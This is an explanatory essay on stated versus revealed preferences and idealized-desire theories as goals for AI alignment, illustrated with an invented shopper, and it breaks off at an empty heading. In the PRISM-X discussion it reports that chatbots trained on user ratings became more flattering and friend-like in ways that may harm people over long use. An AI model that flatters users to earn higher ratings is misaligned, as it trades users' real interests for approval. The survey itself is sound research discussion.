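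A commitment can still be a poor guide to what someone wants. Ana's may be insincere or out of date, or she may have made it to please somebody. She might also abandon it if she thought about it more. The AI could look for signs that she stands by it, such as whether she repeats it when she has nobody to impress, or complains when the order doesn't reflect it. Even a sincere commitment to eat more fruit does not entitle the AI to refuse her crisps.

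The distinction also helps with the pull of the packet, since what the ten evenings imply depends on how strong the pull is and whether it is an error. When Ana says the packet doesn't affect her, she is reporting how strong the pull is, and the example of the shoppers who chose stockings suggests she could easily be wrong. The AI can measure the pull without her help by moving the crisps to the drawer. When she says she doesn't want the sight of a packet to decide what she eats, she is telling the AI to treat the pull as an error, which it could not have learned by moving the crisps.

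## Experiments in which words and choices disagree

Ana says she prefers fruit but mostly eats crisps. An AI that knows both facts has to decide how much weight to give each. Several research teams have run experiments to address this question. They usually give one program a person's words and another the same person's choices, then check which program better predicts the person's next choice.

### Written instructions and past choices

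*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) made this comparison with gambles. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose lotteries for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received the person's 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs.

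Participants had a reason to write clearly, because a lottery chosen by one of the agents might determine their bonus. They did not know that the researchers would score the agents against their second set of choices, so they had no reason to follow their own instructions just to make an agent look accurate.

The agent given the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent given the instructions 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, less than half a lottery out of every 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 per cent of the time, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to expose inconsistencies. Two easy choices, which most people make the same way, raised accuracy only to 68 per cent.

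Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in describing their preferences. When Claude instead wrote the instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed them was right 73 per cent of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often.

This shows that text can convey most of the information in people's choices. People may not have noticed the pattern in their own choices, so the result doesn't show that they knew it and failed to express it. Claude's skill as a writer also mattered, since instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

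Results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of them, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who showed inconsistencies like those in Allais's puzzle, where people are especially drawn to a sure prize. Each such inconsistency was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent given instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the agent given choices.

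Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But some of them may have written down a rule they believed in and then broken it. If someone writes "take the higher average payout" and later chooses a sure prize worth less, an agent that followed the written instruction would lose a point.

Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate agent, which is not reliably better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

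Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both choices and instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang suspect that differences in training explain the gap. Someone who gives an assistant both may therefore be accepting a weighting of the two that nobody chose deliberately.

### Reading tastes

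Passages of prose differ in many more ways than lotteries do. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers 34 questions about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of extracts of about 150 words. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. The best methods using the survey answers and some demographic details reached only 61 to 63 per cent.

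Much of the apparent advantage of choices may come from how the model was selected. It was trained in ten stages, and for each test Chung and colleagues kept the stage that scored best on that test. With only ten pairs in a test, luck alone could raise the score a good deal. Logistic regression, which involved no such selection, reached about 62 per cent from the same 90 choices, roughly the same as with the survey answers.

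The order reversed when a language model made the prediction from a prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 61 per cent of the time when given the survey answers and about 56 per cent when given five of the reader's choices. A profile summarising all 90 choices raised its accuracy to 61 per cent.

Chung and colleagues suggest three reasons why the survey did not help more. The questions may have missed what mattered, 60 readers may have been too few to learn from, or people's stated tastes may contradict their choices. The first seems likely, because the survey asked how much readers cared about rich characters and gripping plots, and a 150-word extract has little room for either.

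### Abstract priorities and concrete features

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this kind of mismatch using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was to them that an AI's responses were factual, creative, safe, helpful and so on. They then held about six conversations each. In each one, up to four language models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

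If people's stated priorities match what they reward, then someone who says they care more about facts should give more extra points to a factual answer. Chen and colleagues therefore let the weight on each quality depend on its stated importance:

points for a quality = (β + γ × stated importance) × amount of the quality

A positive γ means that words and ratings agree. To estimate γ, the researchers had to measure how much of each quality an answer contained, and the result depended on how they measured this.

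| How the researchers measured a quality | Example for "factual" | Average γ |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.09, indistinguishable from zero |
| Other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer | How factual they found that model | 0.93, clearly above zero |
| Other participants' impressions of a different quality | How creative they found that model | −0.06 |

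The middle row shows a small effect on a 100-point scale, but the last row suggests that it is specific to the quality people named. People who said they valued facts did favour models that others found factual, but they did not favour answers full of numbers and capital letters. Most of the text features were only weakly related to people's own impressions of the qualities they were meant to measure, so at least part of the apparent gap between words and ratings came from the researchers' measurements.

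The survey had left out length, the feature that people rewarded most. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others earned about 5.6 more points. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, but people's priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict that weight. An AI might likewise learn more from Ana's remark that the last pears were too hard than from her statement that she values healthy food.

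Neither words nor ratings helped much with prediction. A model of the average participant ordered 65.8 per cent of answer pairs correctly. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve this. The best personal information, whether written feedback or a record of which models the person had liked, added 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant added 1.11.

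People differed in stable ways, but six conversations were too few to show how any one person differed. When Chen and colleagues estimated a person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. Ellis and Huang's agent learned much more about a person from two choices between lotteries, presumably because people can differ about a lottery in fewer ways.

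### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back to try four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was the same model trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and the third was also trained to adapt to the individual's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the person.

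| Chatbot | Share of first answers chosen as the favourite |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Ordinary | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% |

The experiment in the last row did not separate words from choices, so its result does not show that choices are a better guide than words. Some descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment, while others summarised the person's earlier ratings as well as their statements. The chatbot with the description also wrote the shortest answers, and once Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, it was no longer significantly less popular than the ordinary one.

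Kirk and colleagues also tested more directly what people's statements reveal. They gave the language model GPT-4o each person's demographic details and their own account of their values and what they wanted from an AI. GPT-4o then read the person's four conversations and guessed which chatbot they had ranked first. It was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

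Perfect accuracy was not a realistic target, because participants' own rankings and 0-to-100 ratings of the four chatbots gave the same favourite only 69 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues also recorded less deliberate behaviour, namely which chatbot people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals agreed with people's explicit judgements about the best chatbot only 30 to 39 per cent of the time.

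Comparing words with choices is complicated because some choices are also statements. Someone who rates an answer 80 out of 100 is telling the researchers what they think of it, though Chen and colleagues call the rating a revealed preference. Chung and colleagues use the same term for picking an extract. In PRISM-X, such ratings agreed with what people said they would pay for each chatbot 72 per cent of the time, and agreed much less well with where people directed their attention. For some purposes, the distinction between what people do deliberately and what they do without much thought may matter more than the one between words and choices.

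The stated preferences also seemed stable. When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their views, even though the share using chatbots every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. The 92 per cent figure probably overstates the stability, since the choice-blindness experiments found that people often accept and defend choices they never made. But participants could also edit their statements, and more than half made no changes.

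Kirk and colleagues asked people how acceptable various sources of information were for personalising a chatbot. Their stated preferences and their ratings of answers scored highest, and physiological responses and psychological characteristics scored lowest.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied a similar gap for decades, because governments and courts sometimes need to put a price on things nobody buys. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, lawyers had to work out how much cleaning up the Alaskan coast was worth. One method is to ask people how much they would pay, but people tend to name larger sums when they don't have to hand over the money, which is called hypothetical bias.

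List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 experimental studies in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three on average. A later review of 132 studies by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu put the factor at about two, according to Ohio State University's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering surveys*. Some of those studies had people spend real money in a classroom set up as a shop.

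If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, an AI could divide stated values by that factor, and even the uncorrected values would rank the options correctly. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration once proposed halving hypothetical values. But List and Gallet found that the size of the bias depends on how researchers ask and on whether the good is private or public, like clean air. Suppose Ana says she would pay £6 to protect a wood and £4 for a box of fruit. If she exaggerates the first by a factor of three and the second by 1.5, she would actually pay £2 for the wood and about £2.67 for the fruit, which reverses the order of her stated values.

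Penn and Hu found that warning people about the bias reduced it by 41 per cent, stressing that their answers mattered by 95 per cent, and asking how certain they were by 99 per cent. An AI could use the last two methods by telling Ana that it will place the order as soon as she answers, or by asking how sure she is.

All these figures use real payments as the correct value. Hu warns that the "real" spending also took place in experiments, where people may have known that researchers were watching. Real payments can also understate how much people value public goods, because someone can care a great deal about a clean coast and still pay little, hoping that others will pay for it.

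### When choices disagree with prices

People are also inconsistent when the stakes are real. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a pattern now called preference reversal. For example, one bet might offer a 90 per cent chance of £4 and another a 30 per cent chance of £12, so that both are worth £3.60 on average. Many people choose the first bet when asked to choose between them, but put a higher price on the second when asked to value each separately.

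Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments they had designed to discredit the finding. They tried to rule out explanations such as a lack of real incentives, but the reversals persisted.

Someone with these preferences could lose money without any bet taking place. Suppose Ana prefers the safe bet, but would buy or sell the long shot for £5 and the safe bet for £3.50. A trader could sell her the long shot, let her swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet back, leaving her £1.50 poorer.

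A common explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they name a price, and to the chance of winning when they choose. The conflicting prices and choices are both things people do with money at stake, so an AI that relied entirely on Ana's behaviour would still have to decide whether her choices or her prices show what she wants.

### Engagement and stated wishes

On social media, an engagement-based ranking algorithm selects posts that it predicts a user will reply to, share or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the selections of one such algorithm, Twitter's, with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from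 accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier. Across all topics, its selection also contained more hostility towards the other political side and left users feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the chronological list, so for political tweets, engagement conflicted with what users said they wanted.

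Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, by picking the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that user had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. A platform that followed people's stated preferences might therefore please them more and show them fewer views they disagreed with.

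A real platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including civil ones from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the list was much less hostile and did not show users more of their own side. The audit covered one site at one time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Why longer visits can mean unhappier users

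Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make the same mistake even if it cared only about its users and not about advertising money. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. The thoughtful side gets an average value v from each post and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each post there is a probability q that it wants another. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. But there is also a probability p that a post appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the user visits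 at all, then on average

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wants and the second covers those they cannot resist. The user's thoughtful side decides whether to visit, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows an example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
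|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that looked only at the length of visits could not tell the second row from the third. If it kept making its content more moreish, visits would get longer until they reached ten posts, when the net benefit would be zero. Any further increase would make the user quit abruptly. But changes that make content more moreish can benefit users, up to a point, if they also make posts more valuable.

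The model suggests that some behaviour is better evidence of what a person wants than other behaviour. The impulsive side can keep a user scrolling, but only the thoughtful side decides to open the site. Milli and colleagues cite work that uses return visits for this reason. An AI in Ana's kitchen might similarly give more weight to what she puts on a shopping list on Sunday than to what she eats at ten at night.

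Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is the same kind of normative assumption as treating the pull of Ana's crisps as an error, and it is why a long visit can be a bad one in their model. Someone who thought impulsive enjoyment also counted would add a benefit for every post the user could not resist, and some of the losses in the table would shrink or disappear.

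### What counts as success

An experiment can show whether words or choices are the better guide only if it has a measure of success, and that measure may favour one of them from the start. Suppose one AI, trained on Ana's choices, always predicts crisps, while another, trained on her words, always predicts fruit. Suppose too that seeing the packet tempts her as much as estimated earlier, so that she would choose fruit about 65 per cent of the time if the crisps were in a drawer.

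| Test | AI that predicts crisps | AI that predicts fruit |
|---|---|---|
| What she eats with the crisps on the table | 80% correct | 20% correct |
| What she eats with the crisps in the drawer | 35% correct | 65% correct |
| What she says she prefers | 0% correct | 100% correct |

Ana is the same person in every row. A researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that her choices reveal her preferences better than her words do. But by choosing that test, the researcher has already assumed that Ana wants what she eats when the packet is in view.

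Ellis and Huang call their participants' second set of choices the "ground truth". They acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear where words and choices diverge, for example because people give too much weight to the present. Their lotteries probably involved little temptation, so treating choices as true preferences is more reasonable there than in Ana's kitchen, but it is still doubtful for people who broke their own rules. The experiment shows that past choices predict similar choices slightly better than short written instructions do. That is useful to an AI whatever its target, but it doesn't show that the AI should serve the choices it predicts.

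The simulated timeline in the Twitter audit has the opposite bias. Milli and colleagues built it from the tweets users said they wanted, so it was bound to score well on stated preferences. The results for anger and hostility are more informative because users reported those separately.

One way to get an independent standard is to set in advance what something is worth to a participant, which economists call inducing a value. They might promise to pay the participant £5 for a token, then compare bids for it made with real and imaginary money. Using this method, Cherry and colleagues found in 2004 that hypothetical and real bids still differed considerably. The experiment in which guides advised tourists about mushrooms worked similarly. Such studies can show how accurately people communicate a value they have been given, but not whether Ana's words or her choice of snacks reflects her own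 preference.

For preferences people bring with them, researchers can at least check whether several measures of success agree, which is better evidence than any one measure alone. PRISM-X came closest to this. The chatbot adapted to each person did best in first-answer choices, final rankings, ratings and the amounts people said they would pay, and it also drew slightly more of their attention.

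But people gave all these responses in a single session that lasted 52 minutes on average. The two chatbots trained on ratings were also more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and people rated conversations with these traits more highly. Kirk and colleagues warn that the same traits may harm people over months of use. To find out, researchers would have to follow up with the participants later and decide whether to trust how much they still used the chatbot or what they said it had done for them.

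## What people would want after ideal reflection

Testing whether Ana's words or her choices are the better guide to what she prefers requires a standard independent of both. Philosophers have proposed using what she would want if she knew more and thought about it better. Ana is invented, so her answer could be stipulated as fruit on weekdays and crisps at weekends. For a real person, someone would have to work it out, after first specifying who begins the reflection, what improves along the way and whose verdict counts at the end.

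### Informed desires and ideal advisors

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that when someone who knows two options well prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, the preference shows that this option does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick later asked what a person would desire with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Most philosophers who built on this are subjectivists about well-being, who hold that the informed desire makes something good for a person rather than merely indicating that it is good.

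Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) begins with a person's current desires and puts them through what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when those facts matter, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards them. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment. He expected the treatment to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs and reactions generalised from untypical cases, such as a fear of all dogs that began with one bite.

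The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that vivid thoughts can corrupt people as well as correct them. An honest official who kept picturing everything a bribe could buy might start taking bribes, and the new desire would be rational by Brandt's test.

Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an advisor. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His advisor is Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who has full and vivid knowledge of his situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and this is what counts, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want to drink himself. The difference matters whenever the improvements change what a person needs. An Ana with perfect self-control could keep a cupboard full of crisps, but she might advise the actual Ana to buy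 one bag at a time.

In 1989 David Lewis proposed a dispositional theory of value. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't desire it. "We" refers to the speaker and people with similar dispositions, so a value for one population need not be a value for another.

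In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith objected that a theory built on desires has no reason to favour desires about desires over whichever desire is stronger. Smith instead considers what a fully rational version of a person would want the actual person to do. This version has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires coherent. Smith adds that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. They could still want different snacks, because a person's tastes can be part of the circumstances. Smith accepts that if rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind his theory describes.

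| Account | What it asks about Ana's crisps |
|---|---|
| Brandt | Would her craving survive repeated, vivid reminders of the facts? |
| Railton | Would a fully informed Ana want the actual Ana to want crisps? |
| Lewis | If she could imagine both diets perfectly, would she want to crave crisps? |
| Smith | Would every fully rational person want someone in her position to eat them? |

The answers could easily differ. Ana might still crave salt after any number of reminders, even though she would be glad to lose the craving if she imagined life without it.

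### Proposals for AI

These accounts suggest a way to give an AI a goal without listing anyone's values. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses that term for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea as a definition of the utility of a possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after ideal reflection

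The definition can't be used until someone specifies what the reflection involves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known attempt in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B should give him box B, because Fred would ask for it if he knew. The full proposal extends this to humanity, with an AI predicting what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had spent longer growing up together. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* adds more self-control, and time to hear more arguments, provided they don't hack the listener's brain.

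"Coherent" means that the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also wanted it to track three reasons for caution. Chance events might send one person's wishes in many directions, which he called spread. That person's wishes might contradict one another, which he called muddle. And the result might be too distant from the person's present thinking to explain to them easily.

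Yudkowsky described a goal but gave no method for computing it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply a precise definition. The first step is to search for a program that explains data about a real person, such as brain images, and use it as a model of that person. The simulated person has unlimited computing power and as long as they like to think, then outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The simulated person can use the computing power to examine what the AI does and set the number accordingly.

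The AI needs only well-founded beliefs about this simulation's result, so nobody has to run it. Someone can similarly have good evidence about a sum that is too long to finish. If people can tell that torturing humans would lead to a low number, an AI that reasons as well as they do should be able to tell too.

One critic in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, doubted this. If the definition contained the brain images only in a scrambled form that would take an astronomical search to decode, the simulated person and the final number would be the same as before. People would still expect torture to score badly, but the AI could not discover that from the formula. The hope in the discussion was that the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them. Much of what it knew about ideal reflection would then come from people's ordinary words and behaviour.

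Others in the discussion worried that the simulated person would begin alone and have to keep their values from drifting while building a whole society to help them. The person might also simulate an attractive companion and put off the work forever. One participant replied that the person could make their surroundings very pleasant and create colleagues, perhaps as copies of themselves, but conceded that someone who discovered they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Christiano offered the proposal as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

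### Deriving the ideal from a model of the brain

*extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves all the difficult work to simulated people. It proposes that researchers find the procedure by which humans make choices, idealize that procedure by its own criteria, and give an AI the resulting values.

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, developed a plan of this kind in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) and wrote it out as computer code. The plan assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it. The program first looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements. As Ku explains in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, translating a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then applying the algorithm must give the same decision as letting the brain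 run and then translating what it does. The program favours algorithms that compress the brain's workings well, explain as much as possible, make the person's beliefs coherent, and make their actions sensible ways of getting what they want.

This preference for sensible agents counts against a reading on which Ana always does the opposite of what she wants. Simplicity alone could not do this in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The preference is a normative assumption, which Ku states openly and calls charity.

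The program then simulates all the ways the person might change and forms a compromise among the values they would end up with. A future counts for more if it satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value, if it is more likely, and if it preserves more of who they were. Ku's full rule is complicated, but a simple version shows how it could work. Suppose Ana has only three possible futures, and the weight of each is the product of three scores.

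| Ana's future | Meets her standards | Still like Ana | Likelihood | Weight | Fruit she would want per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads about food and thinks it over | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 5 |
| Carries on as before | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 1 |
| Absorbs a friend's slogans about snacks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 7 |

The weighted average is about 3.4 portions of fruit, which none of the three future Anas would choose. The slogans have almost no effect, because they would change her too much in ways that don't follow from her own standards.

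One reader asked how the program would recognise such distortions, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards for what to value and how to decide. Whether a taste picked up from friends is a distortion would therefore depend on Ana's standards. That answer is consistent, but it requires those standards to be definite enough for a program to find.

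### What reflection starts from

All of these procedures have to begin with actual people. Brandt's needs the desires someone has now, Railton's needs the temperament Lonnie-Plus shares with Lonnie, and Yudkowsky's needs to know what sort of people humans wish they were. Christiano starts with brain images, and Ku starts with a causal model of the brain. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku accepts that a practical AI would make its best guess from more ordinary data about people, but thinks the AI would still need an accurate concept of what the guess approximates.

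Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses an imaginary robot called Clippy to explain why the starting point for idealization is awkward. Clippy's programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a particular slot in its code, so anyone can read its values there and make it cleverer or better informed without changing the slot. Humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, and idealization is supposed to turn them into coherent values. Designers can't check that the process has preserved a person's values, because on this view those values are whatever the process produces.

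A mistake about what a person values at the start can also remain after every later improvement. Suppose that learning everything about food would add 1 to the value Ana puts on fruit. If her choices on the ten evenings reflect what she values, her preference for crisps would shrink from 1.39 to 0.39. If the sight of the packet misled her, her preference for fruit would grow from 0.61 to 1.61. An AI that had not separated her wants from her errors could therefore simulate her with perfect information and still choose the wrong snack for her.

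### Whether one mind could compare every life

Railton's advisor has to know what each available life would be like for the person living it. In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could know this. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who had sampled many possible first kisses could not experience the next one as a person who had never kissed anybody would. Other lives also depend on ignorance. Growing up in a closed religious community partly means not knowing what people do elsewhere, and an advisor who knows everything can't experience that.

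A defender could let the advisor forget each life before the next and recover all the memories afterward. But remembering a first kiss among a thousand others is a new experience and may not convey what the kiss was like. Rosati added that how a life strikes someone depends on their character. A shy person and a bold one would learn different things from the same party, and no single character can take in every life as the person living it would.

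Another reply is to compare only two lives at a time, with a fresh advisor for each pair. Each advisor has less to remember, but their preferences can form a circle, in which one prefers a career in music to one in medicine, another prefers medicine to farming, and a third prefers farming to music. Someone would then have to decide which advisor to overrule.

These difficulties grow with the size of the choice. An AI that stocks Ana's kitchen has to forecast how she would feel after a week of pears or a week of crisps, and she could try both without becoming a different person. The objection is much more serious for a choice between careers, or for Yudkowsky's attempt to extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive. Sobel, who helped devise the objection, still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible available.

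### Whether the improved self has authority

An advisor who did know everything relevant might be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world of intricate light patterns bouncing between tiny machines, computing something no present-day human could understand. The closest comparison the giant can offer is abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the giant gravely tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his improved self has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

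Ordinary intuitions about animals add to the doubt. Few people deciding whether to put down an old dog would want to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had started out as that dog. If the dog's descendant has no special authority over what is good for the dog, we need a reason to think Ana's descendant has such authority over what is good for Ana.

Rosati made the same point about people. To absorb full information, Ana might have to change so much that she would have no reason to care what her changed self wanted for her. An advisor with far greater abilities might even see her life as people see a life with severe brain damage, and think her better off dead. David Velleman had raised a related difficulty for Brandt in 1988. The same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them, and an instruction to consider every fact vividly does not specify which picture to use.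 For example, Ana may react differently to a pear if she thinks of it as a dose of sugar than if she thinks of it as something a neighbour grew, and both thoughts may be accurate.

Rosati proposed a repair in 1996, under which an idealization counts only if the actual person would care about its results while thinking in ordinary good conditions, that is, awake, calm, sober and not overlooking anything obvious. Ana might well accept advice from a version of herself that had spent a month trying different kinds of fruit, but refuse it from the galaxy-sized brain. Similarly, Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time but is not much cleverer than he is, and he says he trusts it more because it is so mundane.

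A drawback of this repair is that people can refuse improvements they need. Some might endorse a way of reflecting that fixed their beliefs early and never exposed them to the facts. Objecting that they would not choose this if they were better informed appeals to the improved self whose authority is in question. The drawback seems acceptable for modest improvements, because an AI would need a very good argument to override Ana on the advice of an improved self she didn't recognise.

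### Why improve desires at all?

If desires make things good for people, it is puzzling that anyone should want to correct them. David Enoch pressed this in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the example of a watch. People change the battery so that the watch will show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have that reason to change the battery. Enoch thought that subjectivists likewise lack this reason to correct desires. They naturally start from what people actually want, but this gives implausible answers. Improving desires gives better answers, but the obvious explanation is that the improved desires detect what was already good.

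Enoch considered other explanations. One is that people already try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it is good for them. He replied that this practice presupposes independent facts about value. He conceded that his argument does not defeat subjectivists who openly aim to revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists do.

Sobel's main answer compares idealization to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might make sure the taster is equally hungry for each sample, clean the palate between flavours and vary the order. They don't need to know the answer in advance, and the test can even be double-blind. The precautions make the taster's experience of each flavour more accurate. In the same way, information improves a desire by making it a desire for the option as it really is. If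 Ana wants pears because she imagines they are sweet, when in fact they are woody, she desires pears as she falsely imagines them.

Sobel also denies that subjectivists must start from actual desires. Enoch thought they must, because the appeal of subjectivism is that a person's good should not be alien to them. But a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is offering something that would suit the child, even though the child doesn't want it yet.

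This is a good defence of accurate forecasts, but not of everything people have called an improvement. Carlsmith lists eight people whose desires seem mistaken. Only one has straightforwardly misunderstood what he is bringing about. He wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Another has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't have that desire. Knowing more about the co-worker's suffering might not remove it. A designer who removes the desire has decided that her wish to be rid of it should take priority, and one who adds empathy, calm or consistency has made a similar judgement.

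In Ana's case, Sobel's argument supports telling the simulated version of her how ripe the pears are and how she would feel an hour after the crisps, but not making her more disciplined first. Such changes may still be worth making, but a designer needs a separate reason for each one.

### Learning where a value came from

Some information is about the person's own values and how they acquired them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that use the evolutionary origin of a value to cast doubt on it. In a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that they once took a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection works on values in a similar way,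 because it favours attitudes that help people reproduce, whether or not those attitudes are correct.

Dale and Saad show that evidence about evolution can count against a person's moral belief even if correct values are just the ones that survive that person's reflection. Their example is someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose this person would discard the belief on reflection if they knew everything, including certain facts about evolution. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief by the person's own standard.

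Ana might hold a belief like this. If she buys few pears because they go off and she thinks waste is always wrong, giving up her belief about waste would remove a reason not to buy more. Her enjoyment of pears is less vulnerable, because liking a taste is not a claim that anything is true. People probably like sweet things because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but learning this would not show that her enjoyment is unfounded. It might still put her off pears, and a designer would then have to decide whether her reaction was an insight or only a side effect.

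Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. They recommend building AIs that people can correct later and that err toward changing their values too little in response to the arguments. A powerful AI that wrongly abandoned a value could do irreversible harm, whereas people could still persuade a cautious AI to give up a value it should not hold.

### The order of reflection

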